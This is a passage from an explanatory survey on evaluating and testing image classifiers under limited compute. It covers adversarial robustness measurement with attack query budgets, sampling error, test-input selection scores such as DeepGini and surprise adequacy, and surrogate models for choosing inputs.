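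Scionis and colleagues use a similar procedure with *minimum-norm attacks*, which search for the smallest alteration that causes an error and, after finding one, keep searching for a smaller one. AutoAE and AutoAttack instead search for an error within a fixed ε. If *d* is the size of the smallest alteration found for a picture, the picture counts as robust at every ε below *d*. One run therefore gives the whole *robustness curve*, which shows robust accuracy at every ε.

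The curve is useful because the usual choice of ε is somewhat arbitrary and can decide which of two networks looks better. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for the CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, which measures a perturbation by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values. The 8/255 limit uses ℓ∞, the largest absolute change to any one value. Two other measures are ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, the number of changed values.

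Scionis and colleagues judge an attack by comparing it with the strongest result they can get from a large pool of attacks. For each picture, they keep the smallest successful alteration that any attack in the pool found. The robustness curve computed from these alterations is the *attack frontier*. Each attack in the pool gets up to 1,000 queries per run, and most can also restart from five random points and aim at nine wrong classes, which brings the total for one method to as many as 15,000 queries per picture. That is far too many for routine testing, so the aim is to get close to the frontier with far fewer.

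They measure closeness by the area under the robustness curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack:

optimality = (*R* − *A*) / (*R* − *F*)

*A* is the area under the curve of the attack being scored, and *F* is the area under the frontier. *R* is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, up to the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%.

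The greedy procedure then allocates the budget in blocks of 100 queries or more. In each round, it computes the gain in average optimality per added query for every attack it could add or lengthen. Suppose 100 more queries for one attack would raise optimality by 0.5 points, and a new 400-query attack would raise it by 1.2. The procedure would lengthen the existing attack, because that gains 0.005 points per query instead of 0.003.

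The procedure produced sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. For ℓ∞, the smallest set uses 800 queries on one minimum-norm method and the other 3,200 on two versions of Auto-PGD, more than half of them for restarts. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later if the budget grows.

Scionis and colleagues chose the sets using 17 of their 30 defences and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 pictures per network and measure. Optimality on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the allocation works about as well on networks that were not used to choose it. The table below shows the number of those 13 defences on which the sets did at least as well as AutoAttack.

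| Measure of perturbation size | Optimality, 4,000 queries | Optimality, 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at the usual ε, 12,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The sets do best on ℓ2. At the usual ε, even the 4,000-query set gave a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 held-out defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per picture. On ℓ∞, which most published tests use, AutoAttack was still stronger at the usual ε by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or two pictures in 1,000.

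AutoAttack also needs far fewer queries on weak networks. When a network has no robust accuracy, AutoAttack can show this with about 200 queries per picture, while the smallest set still uses its full 4,000. The extra queries produce the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, which matters only to a tester who needs more than one ε. The sets are also limited to attacks that use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they do not faithfully test networks that hide or distort their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch such networks.

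### The two errors that a small budget causes

A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe, because a longer search might have worked. The measured robust accuracy on the tested pictures is therefore either correct or too high. Testing more pictures doesn't reduce this bias, because the same weak attack will miss the same kinds of weakness in them.

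Liu, Cheng and colleagues attacked 35 CIFAR-10 defences with 100 steps of PGD, or about 200 queries per picture, and compared the results with AutoAttack's. PGD overstated robust accuracy by three points or less for 30 of the defences, by six points for one, and by 18 to 51 points for the other four. Two of the networks had almost the same robust accuracy under PGD, 66.7% and 66.8%, but 36.5% and 65.9% respectively under AutoAttack.

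The PGD test covered all 10,000 pictures, so a conventional margin of error would have been less than one percentage point either way. That margin would not have accounted for pictures that withstood PGD but would have been misclassified under a stronger attack.

Too few pictures cause a different error, which can go in either direction. If a tester draws *n* pictures at random and a share *p* of them survive, the 95% margin of error is about

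±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With robust accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.3 points for 500 pictures, ±3.0 for 1,000, ±1.4 for 5,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. For very small samples, or accuracy close to 0% or 100%, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval is safer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a slightly tighter version.

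Published tests vary in size. RobustBench uses 10,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 pictures per network. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) attacked 500 pictures and used the network's output scores to extend the result to 10,000. This works if those scores reliably indicate how close the network is to misclassifying a picture.

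Comparing two networks takes fewer pictures if both are tested on the same ones, because only the pictures on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the networks have similar robust accuracy and their results differ on 10% of 1,000 pictures, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about ±2 points. With a separate random sample for each network, it would be more than ±4 points.

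Testers can also use the one-way bias to save queries. Scionis and colleagues describe a tester who has run the 12,000-query set on an established defence and wants to know whether a new one is better. The tester first runs the 4,000-query set on the new defence, using the same pictures. If the new defence's curve is below the old one's everywhere, the tester can reject it, because more queries could only lower its curve further. In their example, the gap at the usual ε is 31 points, which is too large for sampling error to matter. If the gap were one or two points, the tester would need more pictures before rejecting the new defence.

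### Spending ten million queries

Suppose a tester has 10 million queries for a network with robust accuracy near 60%:

| Attack | Queries per picture | Pictures | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest set from Scionis and colleagues | 4,000 | 2,500 | ±1.9 points |
| AutoAttack | about 5,900 | about 1,700 | ±2.3 points |
| Largest set from Scionis and colleagues | 12,000 | 833 | ±3.3 points |

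(For the network on which AutoAttack needed 7,566 queries per picture, the budget would cover about 1,320 pictures. The margin would still be ±2.3 points, because the formula gives a smaller margin for a share of 77% than for one of 60%.)

Going from the smallest set to the largest widens the margin by 1.4 points. The wider margin is worth accepting if the extra 8,000 queries remove enough bias. On the 13 held-out defences, these queries lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 0.1 points for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.5 for ℓ1. The largest drop for ℓ∞ was 0.6 points, and for the held-out networks with robust accuracy near 60% the drop was 0.1 points or less. For ℓ1, one network's measured accuracy fell by 3.2 points, from 35.2% to 32.0%.

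To weigh the two errors against each other, the tester can add the square of the bias to the square of the standard error, which is the margin divided by 1.96. Let *B* be the total budget in queries, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the queries per picture of the weaker and stronger attack. The stronger attack gives the smaller total error if it lowers measured robust accuracy by more than

√(*p*(1 − *p*) × (*q*₂ − *q*₁) / *B*)

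For the two sets in the example, the threshold is 1.4 points. The smaller set is therefore the better choice for ℓ∞, where the larger set removes far less bias than that. The larger set is better for the ℓ1 network that dropped by 3.2 points, even though it leaves room for fewer inputs. The formula assumes that the stronger attack has no remaining bias. Any remaining bias lowers the threshold, because errors in the same direction add up.

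The threshold also falls as the budget grows. With 1 million queries it is 4.4 points, so almost any tester should prefer more pictures. At 40 million queries, the smallest set covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, so any extra queries can only go to stronger attacks.

These comparisons start from attacks that are already fairly strong. Running the 200-query PGD attack on the whole suite would take 2 million queries and give a margin of ±1 point, but the attack's bias could be 1 point or 51. The tester has to rule out a large bias before worrying about the margin.

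### Getting more from the same queries

A tester can cover many pictures and still use a strong attack by running an attack that needs few queries on all of them, then a stronger one on a random sample of those the network still classifies correctly. For the network with 66.8% robust accuracy under PGD and 65.9% under AutoAttack, running PGD on all 10,000 pictures uses 2 million queries. The other 8 million are enough to run AutoAttack on about 800 of the pictures the network still classifies correctly. If it classifies 98.7% of those correctly under AutoAttack, the estimated robust accuracy is 0.668 × 0.987, or 65.9%. The margin of error is about ±1.1 percentage points, compared with ±2.4 if the whole budget is used on AutoAttack.

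On the network that fell from 66.7% to 36.5%, only about 55% of the sampled survivors would withstand the stronger attack. The tester would discover the 30-point bias and still have a margin of error of about ±2.4 points. The estimate is valid only if the tester samples the survivors at random rather than picking those that look easiest to break.

Another way to save queries is to stop attacking pictures on which an attack is unlikely to succeed. Adaptive Auto Attack, proposed by Liu, Cheng and colleagues, sorts the pictures by loss before each restart and drops a growing share of those with the lowest loss, eventually up to 97%. It also uses earlier successes to choose where to start the next search. On the network with 65.9% robust accuracy, it needed about 6.7 million queries for all 10,000 pictures, roughly a tenth of AutoAttack's count, and found a robust accuracy 0.1 points lower. Dropped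 pictures count as robust, so the result still covers the whole suite, and any error from dropping them makes the network look more robust than it is.

With this method, 10 million queries cover the entire suite for many ordinary defences, and the trade-off between testing more pictures and using more queries on each mostly disappears. But the method relies on gradients, so part of the budget should go to running the gradient-free Square Attack on a random sample of the pictures that survive.

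Better attacks can save as much compute as better allocation. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time. Hou and colleagues reduce the computation in each step. The network's internal values change less and less from one step to the next, so their attack recomputes a layer only when its input has changed enough and otherwise reuses the old result. Training a network with this attack gave similar robustness for 30% of the usual computation. A tester who counts queries would miss this saving, because each pass counts as one query even if it skips most of the computation.

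### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Robust accuracy near 60% is common in research on defences, but a tester of a finished product often hopes to find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately

*r* = 3 / *n*

After 300 random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so it can't support a claim stronger than 3 in 10,000, however much computing power the tester has.

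A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. Estimating a rare failure rate takes more tests than putting a limit on it. A tester needs about 15 failures to estimate the rate to within half its value. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, that takes about 150,000 tests, or 600 million queries at 4,000 per test.

In adversarial testing, *r* is the share of inputs on which the chosen attack succeeds within its query limit. If PGD with a limit of 200 queries fails on all 300 randomly chosen pictures, that attack probably succeeds on fewer than 1% of such pictures, but a stronger attack might succeed on half of them.

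The 3/*n* rule requires random tests because it assumes that every test has the same chance *r* of failing, independently of the others. Hand-picked inputs violate this assumption. If a tester chooses 300 clear daytime photographs for a driving system and finds no failures, the failure rate at night is still unknown. If the tester instead chooses the 300 photographs that look hardest and 30 of them fail, 10% is a poor estimate of how often the system fails in general. Picking suspicious inputs is a good way to find failures, but to estimate a failure rate the tester has to know how likely each input was to be picked.

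Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Three hundred consecutive frames from one video show almost the same scene, so if the first is safe, the others probably are too. Testing all three hundred may provide little more information than testing one.

Results from a random sample apply only to the collection it was drawn from. Xie and colleagues took a million pictures from a large collection of captioned photographs and used them to attack networks trained for ImageNet. They found a significant gap between robustness on this set and on the ImageNet test set. Sampling error from a smaller test might explain part of such a gap, but the two sets also contain different kinds of pictures, and testing more ImageNet pictures would not have revealed that difference. To estimate a product's failure rate, a tester therefore has to sample from the inputs that the product will receive.

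## Selecting inputs from the network's own outputs

Testing an accurate network on a random subset of the test suite yields few errors to study. *Test selection* means choosing a subset of the suite, or an order for going through it, to make better use of a small budget. The most common methods run the network on every unlabelled picture, compute a score from its response, and give the highest-scoring pictures to people to label.

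### How the scores work

The simplest scores use only the probabilities that a classifier gives to the classes. DeepGini, which dates from 2020, measures how evenly the network spreads them:

DeepGini = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the probabilities of the *k* classes. The score is the chance that two labels drawn independently from these probabilities would differ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and its maximum is 1 − 1/*k* (0.67 for three classes), when all classes are equally likely.

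The table below shows the score for three pictures, along with the *margin*, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities.

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | DeepGini | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

A tester who can label only one picture would choose C using DeepGini or B using the margin, since a smaller margin means more doubt. Both scores rank A last. If A is really a dog, the tester won't find out until they have labeled nearly every other picture, because scores like these can't detect the network's confident errors.

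*Distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA), the surprise score from the first section, can catch some of these errors because it also uses the training data. The tester runs the network on all the training pictures and stores the activations (the numbers that one layer produces) for each. When the network calls a new picture a cat, the method finds the training cat with the most similar activations and measures the distance *d*₁ between the two. It then measures the distance *d*₂ from that training cat to the nearest training picture of any other class. The score is

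DSA = *d*₁ / *d*₂

If picture A is 12 units from the nearest training cat, and that cat is 8 units from the nearest dog or fox, A scores 12/8 = 1.5. A picture halfway between that cat and the nearest dog or fox scores 4/8 = 0.5. DSA would therefore rank A above many pictures the network is unsure about.

Neuron coverage, which the first section introduced, applies to a set of pictures instead of a single one:

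coverage(*S*) = neurons that at least one picture in *S* activates / all neurons

The tester usually builds the set greedily, each time adding the picture that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Suppose a network has four neurons. Picture A activates two of them, B activates the same two and a third, and C activates only the fourth. The method picks B and then C, which brings coverage to 100%. After that, no picture can add coverage, so the method can't rank the rest. Real networks have the same problem. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few inputs are enough to reach the maximum on some coverage measures.

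A more direct way to avoid choosing near-copies is to measure how different the chosen pictures are from each other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe each picture by a list of features from VGG-16, a network that other researchers trained on a large collection of photographs. If *F* is the table of features, with one row per chosen picture, the *geometric diversity* of the subset is

GD(*S*) = det(*F* × *F*ᵀ)

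This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diversity is 1. If the second picture instead has features (0.9, 0.1), which are close to the first picture's, the diversity drops to 0.01.

DeepGD looks for subsets with both a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity, because diverse pictures aren't necessarily ones the network gets wrong. It starts with 700 random subsets and improves them over 300 rounds. In each round it combines parts of good subsets, favouring pictures the network is uncertain about, and replaces some pictures that the network is fairly certain about and that are similar to the rest. It then keeps the subsets that no other subset beats on both measures, and picks the one closest to the best values found for each.

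In tests on five image classifiers, with each cluster of similar errors counted as one fault, DeepGD found up to 4 percentage points more of the faults that could be found than the next best method. But its search has to score about 210,000 subsets. *CAFD* left DeepGD out of its comparison because an earlier study had found that DeepGD slows down badly on test suites the size of ImageNet.

### Selection saves labels, not runs

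Let *N* be the number of candidate inputs and *b* the number the tester can label. Let *c* be the cost of running the network on one input, *ℓ* the cost of one label, and *s* the cost of computing the scores once the network has run. Running and labelling everything costs *N*(*c* + *ℓ*). With selection, the tester pays *Nc* + *s* + *bℓ*, so the saving is

(*N* − *b*) × *ℓ* − *s*

DeepGini, DSA, neuron coverage and DeepGD all need the network to run on every candidate, so selecting inputs with them doesn't reduce the compute used to run it. When labels require no extra work, selection only adds the overhead *s*.

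Geometric diversity on its own is an exception because its features don't come from the network under test. But the tester still has to run VGG-16, which is far larger than a digit classifier, on every candidate.

### How 15 methods compared

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues covers 1,640 combinations of method, test suite and measure of success. The suites contain digits, film reviews, Android apps that may be malicious, and road pictures for steering networks. Some suites contain only ordinary inputs, and in others half the inputs are corrupted, adversarial or from a different source. Each method chose subsets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, an average of 125. The table gives averages for the 22 classification suites.

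| Method | Errors per 125 inputs | Clusters of errors | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Seconds per suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 16 | 3 | 1.97 | less than 0.1 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 3 | 2.19 | 11 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 7 | 36 | 7 |
| DSA | 105 | 10 | 73 | 81 |

(The times are for choosing 200 inputs.)

DSA took 74 seconds longer than DeepGini and found 46 more errors. Since 47% of the inputs DeepGini chose were errors, it would have needed about 100 more labeled inputs to match DSA, even if that rate stayed the same further down the list. At five seconds each, a person would need more than eight minutes to label them, so the extra computation is worthwhile even for digits.

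DSA's lead may not carry over to other tests. On film reviews, Zhang and colleagues found that the network was wrong on 116 to 124 of the 125 ordinary reviews that DSA chose, while DeepGini's choices contained 60 to 69 errors. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* used reviews from the same collection and found almost no difference between the two scores. Across its 14 networks, DeepGini was slightly better at putting errors among the first 500 inputs. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that DSA was no better than a random order, but they converted it into a coverage measure instead of ranking inputs by the score itself.

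Details of the code could explain part of this disagreement. DSA is supposed to start from the class the network predicts. If a program started from the true class by mistake, it would pick out nearly every error, because a misclassified input tends to lie far from its true class. Zhang and colleagues leave their implementation details to an online repository. A tester who finds that almost every input DSA selects is misclassified should check which class the code uses before trusting the result.

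Neuron coverage did worse than random choice on classification but was the best method for steering networks, where it found 66 errors per subset compared with 38 for random choice. DeepGini and DSA do not apply to steering networks because these output an angle rather than class probabilities.

None of the methods estimated accuracy better than random selection, including four that other researchers had designed for that purpose. One of these, DeepEST, was off by almost 23 points on average, probably because it used DSA to guide its sampling and so picked too many inputs that the network got wrong.

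The tendency to find the same fault repeatedly persisted with larger budgets. With 500 to 1,000 film reviews per subset, DSA found 610 errors on average in fewer than three clusters. DAT, a mixed method that picks uncertain inputs of the familiar kind and random inputs of unfamiliar kinds, found only 193 errors, but from about 17 clusters. DAT's subset is more useful for someone looking for causes to fix.

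### A ceiling on the gain

How much selection can help depends on how often the network fails. If a share *f* of the suite fails, a random subset of *b* inputs contains *f* × *b* errors on average. Even a perfect method can't find more than *b* errors in *b* inputs, so it beats random choice by a factor of at most

*b* / (*f* × *b*) = 1 / *f*

If the suite contains fewer than *b* errors, the perfect method finds all *f* × *N* of them, and the ceiling falls to *N* / *b*.

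Zhang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The table compares the number of errors in their subsets with the number expected in a random subset of 125 inputs, given the network's failure rate.

| Suite | Share failing | Ceiling | Expected from random choice | DeepGini | DSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary digits (LeNet-5) | 1.3% | 63× | 1.65 | 51 (31×) | 60 (36×) |
| Digits, half of them corrupted | 7.9% | 12.6× | 9.9 | 77 (7.7×) | 115 (11.6×) |
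| Film reviews, half of them corrupted | 25% | 4.0× | 31 | 61 (2.0×) | 121 (3.9×) |
| Digits, half of them adversarial | 50% | 2.0× | 62 | 118 (1.9×) | 125 (2.0×) |

For ordinary digits, the largest possible factor over random choice would be 76. The suite contains only 132 errors, though, so even a perfect subset of 150 or 200 would include some inputs the network classifies correctly. In the experiment, random choice found one error on average instead of the expected 1.65, which makes DeepGini look 51 times better. The factor of 31 is more reliable because it uses the expected number rather than the result of a few random draws.

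On the half-adversarial digits, random choice found 61 errors, DeepGini found 118, and DSA found 125, the maximum, since every input it chose was an error. But DSA's errors fell into about 7 clusters, while the errors found by random choice fell into about 11. When half the suite fails, a random subset can find more kinds of failure, and its labels also give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

A tester can estimate the ceiling by labelling 50 random inputs before choosing a method. If the network gets 20 wrong, *f* is about 40%, and selection can find errors at most about 2.5 times as often as random choice. If it gets none wrong, *f* is probably below 6%, by the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, so a good score might find errors at 17 or more times the random rate.

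### Do elaborate methods beat simple scores?

Weiss and Tonella argued in 2022 that simple scores do as well as more elaborate ones, and much of the later evidence supports this. Li and colleagues compared 22 existing methods on six collections of images and texts, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Scores based only on output probabilities had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7. Recent methods designed to find errors ranked between 5.8 and 10.7, although they usually need more information and computation.

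PRIMA, one of the recent methods, makes many altered copies of the inputs and of the network and checks how the outputs change. It took 32 to 71 minutes on test suites of small images, while DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second, evidently not counting the time to run the network. PRIMA's average rank was 5.8, the same as the simple margin's.

Some of these near-ties occur because simple methods already score close to the maximum. The adversarial pictures in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* caused so many errors that even a random order scored 0.80 for finding errors early in the first 500 inputs, where a perfect order scores 1. DeepGini scored 0.964, and the best of the elaborate methods scored 0.966.

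Simple scores can rank adversarial inputs poorly, a weakness newer methods try to fix. Li and colleagues scored rankings by how early the errors appear, with a random order scoring about 50. DeepGini scored 77 to 91 on ordinary test suites but only 50 to 52 on three sets of adversarial pictures. Many attacks presumably keep altering a picture until the network is confident in the wrong class, so DeepGini puts the picture near the end.

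This result is consistent with DeepGini's success on the half-adversarial digits. A tester who labels only the 125 most uncertain inputs can find errors almost every time, even if thousands of confident errors remain at the bottom of the list. Missing those errors matters more when the budget covers a large part of the suite or the tester is specifically worried about them.

Li and colleagues address it with a method called DuFP, which gives each new input a two-part score. For each class, DuFP estimates how densely the training examples lie around the input's activations. The first part of the score is high when another class fits the input almost as well as the predicted class. The second is high when few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby, even if no other class fits better.

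DuFP ranked first on 14 of the 18 suites and second on the other four. It beat DeepGini by only 0.5 to 5 points on ordinary suites, but by 6 to 16 points on the three adversarial sets where DeepGini had failed. It took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per suite. Much of that time went to processing the training data, and a tester can reuse the results for later suites as long as the network stays the same.

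*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* proposes NCIP, which runs every input through 30 copies of the network saved at different points in its training. NCIP scores each input by how much the copies' probabilities differ from those of the final network, then adds the final network's margin to the score. Across 14 networks, NCIP averaged 0.70 for finding errors among the first 500 ordinary inputs, compared with 0.65 for DeepGini.

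That gain requires about 30 times as many forward passes. On the largest image network, scoring took 374 seconds, compared with about 19 for simple scores. The method therefore needs fewer labels but more executions, which makes it a poor choice for a tester whose main expense is running the network. Testers who have only the finished network cannot use it.

*CAFD* aims to find distinct faults rather than individual errors. It trains a small statistical model to predict failures from the network's outputs, the labels of the most similar training pictures, and the concepts that appear in the test picture. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with words, to find which concepts often occur in training pictures that the network gets wrong.

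With a budget of 500 pictures, 1% of ImageNet's test set of 50,000, CAFD found about 405 faults and DeepGini found about 380. On CIFAR-10, where 1% is 100 pictures, CAFD found 75 and DeepGini found 61. The paper reports gains of 21% to 31% over the second-best method at this budget, but those figures match how much of the gap between that method's score and a perfect score CAFD closed. CAFD found 7% to 15% more faults than the second-best method.

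Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on how long each input takes to label. To find another 25 faults on ImageNet, DeepGini would need at least 33 more labels. At five seconds each, these would take less than three minutes, while CAFD needs about 14 minutes of computing to rank the suite. If an expert spent ten minutes on each picture, CAFD would save more than five hours. All three new methods were tested by their own designers, so a tester whose inputs are slow to label should first compare them with DeepGini on a few hundred inputs that already have labels.

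### Labelling road scenes at Hyundai

The carmaker Hyundai had an expensive labelling problem of this kind while developing a network that marks every pixel of a road picture as lane, vehicle, road surface and so on. People have to label each picture by colouring in these areas, or segments, by hand. Hyundai keeps its own costs confidential, but Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, give Google's price at the time as 87 cents for one worker to label one segment. With five to ten segments per picture and three workers to guard against mistakes, a picture would cost $13 to $26, and one second of video roughly $300 to $600.

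Kim and colleagues wanted to know how many pictures Hyundai could leave unlabelled. They used a surprise score that compares each pixel's activations, *a*, with those of training pixels from the same class:

surprise = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average of the training activations and *S* is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary. The score is large when a pixel lies far from the average in a direction where the training pixels vary little. Because *μ* and *S* summarise the training data, the computer doesn't have to compare each new pixel with thousands of training pixels.

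Avoiding those comparisons made the method practical. An earlier surprise score that made them all processed 249 pixels a second, while the new one processed almost 55,000. The team sampled up to 1,000 pixels for each class in a picture, so scoring the 2,186 test pictures would take at most about eight minutes with the new score, compared with 29 hours with the old one. The two scores ranked the pictures almost identically.

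The test pictures already had labels, so the team could work out what would have happened if Hyundai had skipped the least surprising ones and assumed the network was right about them. They scored each result by dividing the overlap between the network's area and the hand-drawn area by the total area the two cover. A score of 1 is perfect, and they counted any score below a chosen threshold as a failure.

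With a threshold of 0.5, Hyundai could skip labelling up to half the pictures, and fewer than 5% of those skipped would contain a failure on vehicles, lanes or road markings. Labelling the whole test set would cost about $28,000 to $57,000 at Google's prices, so skipping half would save $14,000 to $28,000. The network would still have to process every picture, but that costs little compared with labelling.

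Kim and colleagues call the resulting inaccuracy negligible, which may be true when engineers are comparing early designs but is harder to accept for a finished car. Among 1,000 skipped pictures, up to 50 could have a badly outlined vehicle, and the tester would have recorded all of them as correct. The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient, and stricter thresholds leave more failures undetected.

Another company can't assume it could skip the same share, because the 5% figure comes from labels a tester would not normally have. To check, it could label a random sample of the pictures it plans to skip. If 300 sampled pictures contain 15 failures, the failure rate among the skipped pictures is about 5%, give or take 2.5 points, and the company can include those failures in the final accuracy figure.

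### When selection also saves execution

Although the first run must cover every candidate, the chosen subset can save computing on later versions of the network. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* argues this for regression testing, in which developers repeat tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. If a tester runs 10,000 inputs on the first of ten versions and only a chosen 200 on each of the others, the total is 11,800 runs instead of 100,000.

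A subset that contains a disproportionate share of the old version's errors can make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the first version gets 500 of the 10,000 inputs wrong, and 150 of those errors are in the subset of 200. The second version also gets 500 wrong, but only half of them are the same as before. About 75 of the 150 errors in the subset would disappear, and very few new ones would replace them. The failure rate on the subset would fall from 75% to about 38%, although the new version is no better overall.

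To avoid being misled, the tester can also run each new version on a random sample of the other 9,800 inputs. In this example, about 4.3% of them fail, and a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about ±1.3 points. Weighting the two parts by their size gives an overall failure rate of about

0.02 × 38% + 0.98 × 4.3% = 5%

The tester can then see that accuracy hasn't changed. Ten versions would take 20,800 runs, about a fifth of the original number. The sample needs 1,000 extra labels, but the tester can reuse them for every version of a classifier. If the failure rate in the random sample rises, or the product starts to receive different kinds of input, the tester should run the whole suite again and choose a new subset.

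Selection can also save computation when an attack takes many more queries than the single forward pass used for ranking. Attacking 10,000 pictures with 4,000 queries each takes 40 million queries. Ranking them first takes 10,000 queries, and attacking only the 500 most promising takes another 2 million. In an adversarial test the labels usually exist already, so the tester can first remove pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack. The tester can then rank the rest by how far the correct class's score exceeds the next-highest score, with the narrowest margin first.

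The ceiling applies here too, with *f* as the share of attacks that succeed. If the network classifies 90% of the pictures correctly without an attack and 60% under attack, a third of the attacks succeed, and choosing the starting pictures can at most triple the number of successes. If only 2% of attacks succeed, the ceiling is a factor of 50, so a good ranking is much more valuable.

Before relying on a ranking, the tester should attack perhaps 100 random pictures and check that the attack succeeds more often on those with narrow margins. This takes 400,000 queries. Rounding can distort the ranking on a network with very large class scores, like the one in the previous section. The tester can avoid this by comparing the scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

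Simulated driving allows a similar saving if the tester can first run the steering network on recorded pictures and then simulate only the scenes that look risky. This usually doesn't help with a large language model, because the first run on each input already takes most of the compute. To avoid that run, the tester needs a score from a source that uses less compute, such as a smaller model.

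## Selecting inputs without running the full network

A tester without enough compute to run the full system on every candidate input can use a *surrogate model*, a model that imitates the system under test but takes less compute to run. The tester runs the surrogate on all the candidates, and runs the real system only on those that look most likely to make it fail.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

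As before, let *N* be the number of candidates, *b* the number the tester selects and *c* the cost of running the full system once. Let *m* be the cost of running the surrogate on one candidate, and *u* the up-front cost of building it, including any runs of the full system that supply its training data. Running everything costs *Nc*. With a surrogate, the tester pays *u* + *Nm* + *bc*, which is less only if

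(*N* − *b*) × *c* > *u* + *N* × *m*

The left side is the time the avoided runs would have taken. Suppose the tester selects 1,000 of 10,000 candidates, and the surrogate takes 1% as long to run as the full system. The tester avoids 9,000 full runs, but scoring the candidates takes as long as 100 full runs. That leaves the time of 8,900 full runs for building the surrogate, which is 8.9 seconds if a full run takes a millisecond and about six days if it takes a minute.

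A tester who only wants to find failures has another option, which is to run random candidates until enough of them fail. Let *f* be the share of all candidates that fail and *g* the share of selected ones that fail. The selected runs find *gb* failures, and random testing would need *gb*/*f* runs to find as many. The surrogate then pays only if

(*g*/*f* − 1) × *b* × *c* > *u* + *N* × *m*

If a surrogate selects 50 inputs and the full network fails on 30% of them, testing finds 15 failures. If the network fails on 3% of random inputs, random testing needs 500 full runs to find 15 failures, so the surrogate can use as much compute as 450 full runs before random testing becomes more efficient. If the network fails on 20% of random inputs, random testing needs only 75 runs, so the surrogate has to use less compute than 25 full runs.

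### A small network that imitates a classifier

Rahman and Eisty applied the idea to image classifiers. They tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two standard designs, each trained once on MNIST (handwritten digits) and once on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The surrogate was LeNet-5, a much smaller and older network.

To build it, they ran the target network on a starting set of pictures and trained LeNet-5 to make the same predictions, right or wrong. They then altered the pictures in the directions in which LeNet-5's output changed fastest, ran the target on the altered copies, and added the copies on which the two networks' predictions differed to the training set. They repeated this until LeNet-5 matched the target on enough of a separate set of pictures or stopped improving. The process requires the target's predictions, but not true labels or access to the target's internals.

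Rahman and Eisty next made *mutants*, copies of LeNet-5 with small random changes. One kind had noise added to its weights, another had the signs of some neurons' outputs flipped, and a third had neurons swapped. They dropped a fourth kind, with shuffled weights, because it behaved almost exactly like the original. For each adversarial picture, they counted how many mutants gave a different answer from the unchanged LeNet-5. If small changes to the network change its answer, the picture probably lies close to a boundary between classes. They expected the target to misclassify such pictures more often.

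Running every picture through every mutant would be wasteful, so they used a sequential test, which stops counting once the evidence is strong enough. Let *h* be the average share of mutants that change their answer on an ordinary picture. The test compares two hypotheses about an adversarial picture: that mutants change their answer at a rate of *p*₀ = *h* − δ, or at a higher rate of *p*₁ = *h* + δ. After *n* mutants, *z* of which have changed their answer, the usual form of the test computes

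ratio = (*p*₁ / *p*₀)ᶻ × ((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ

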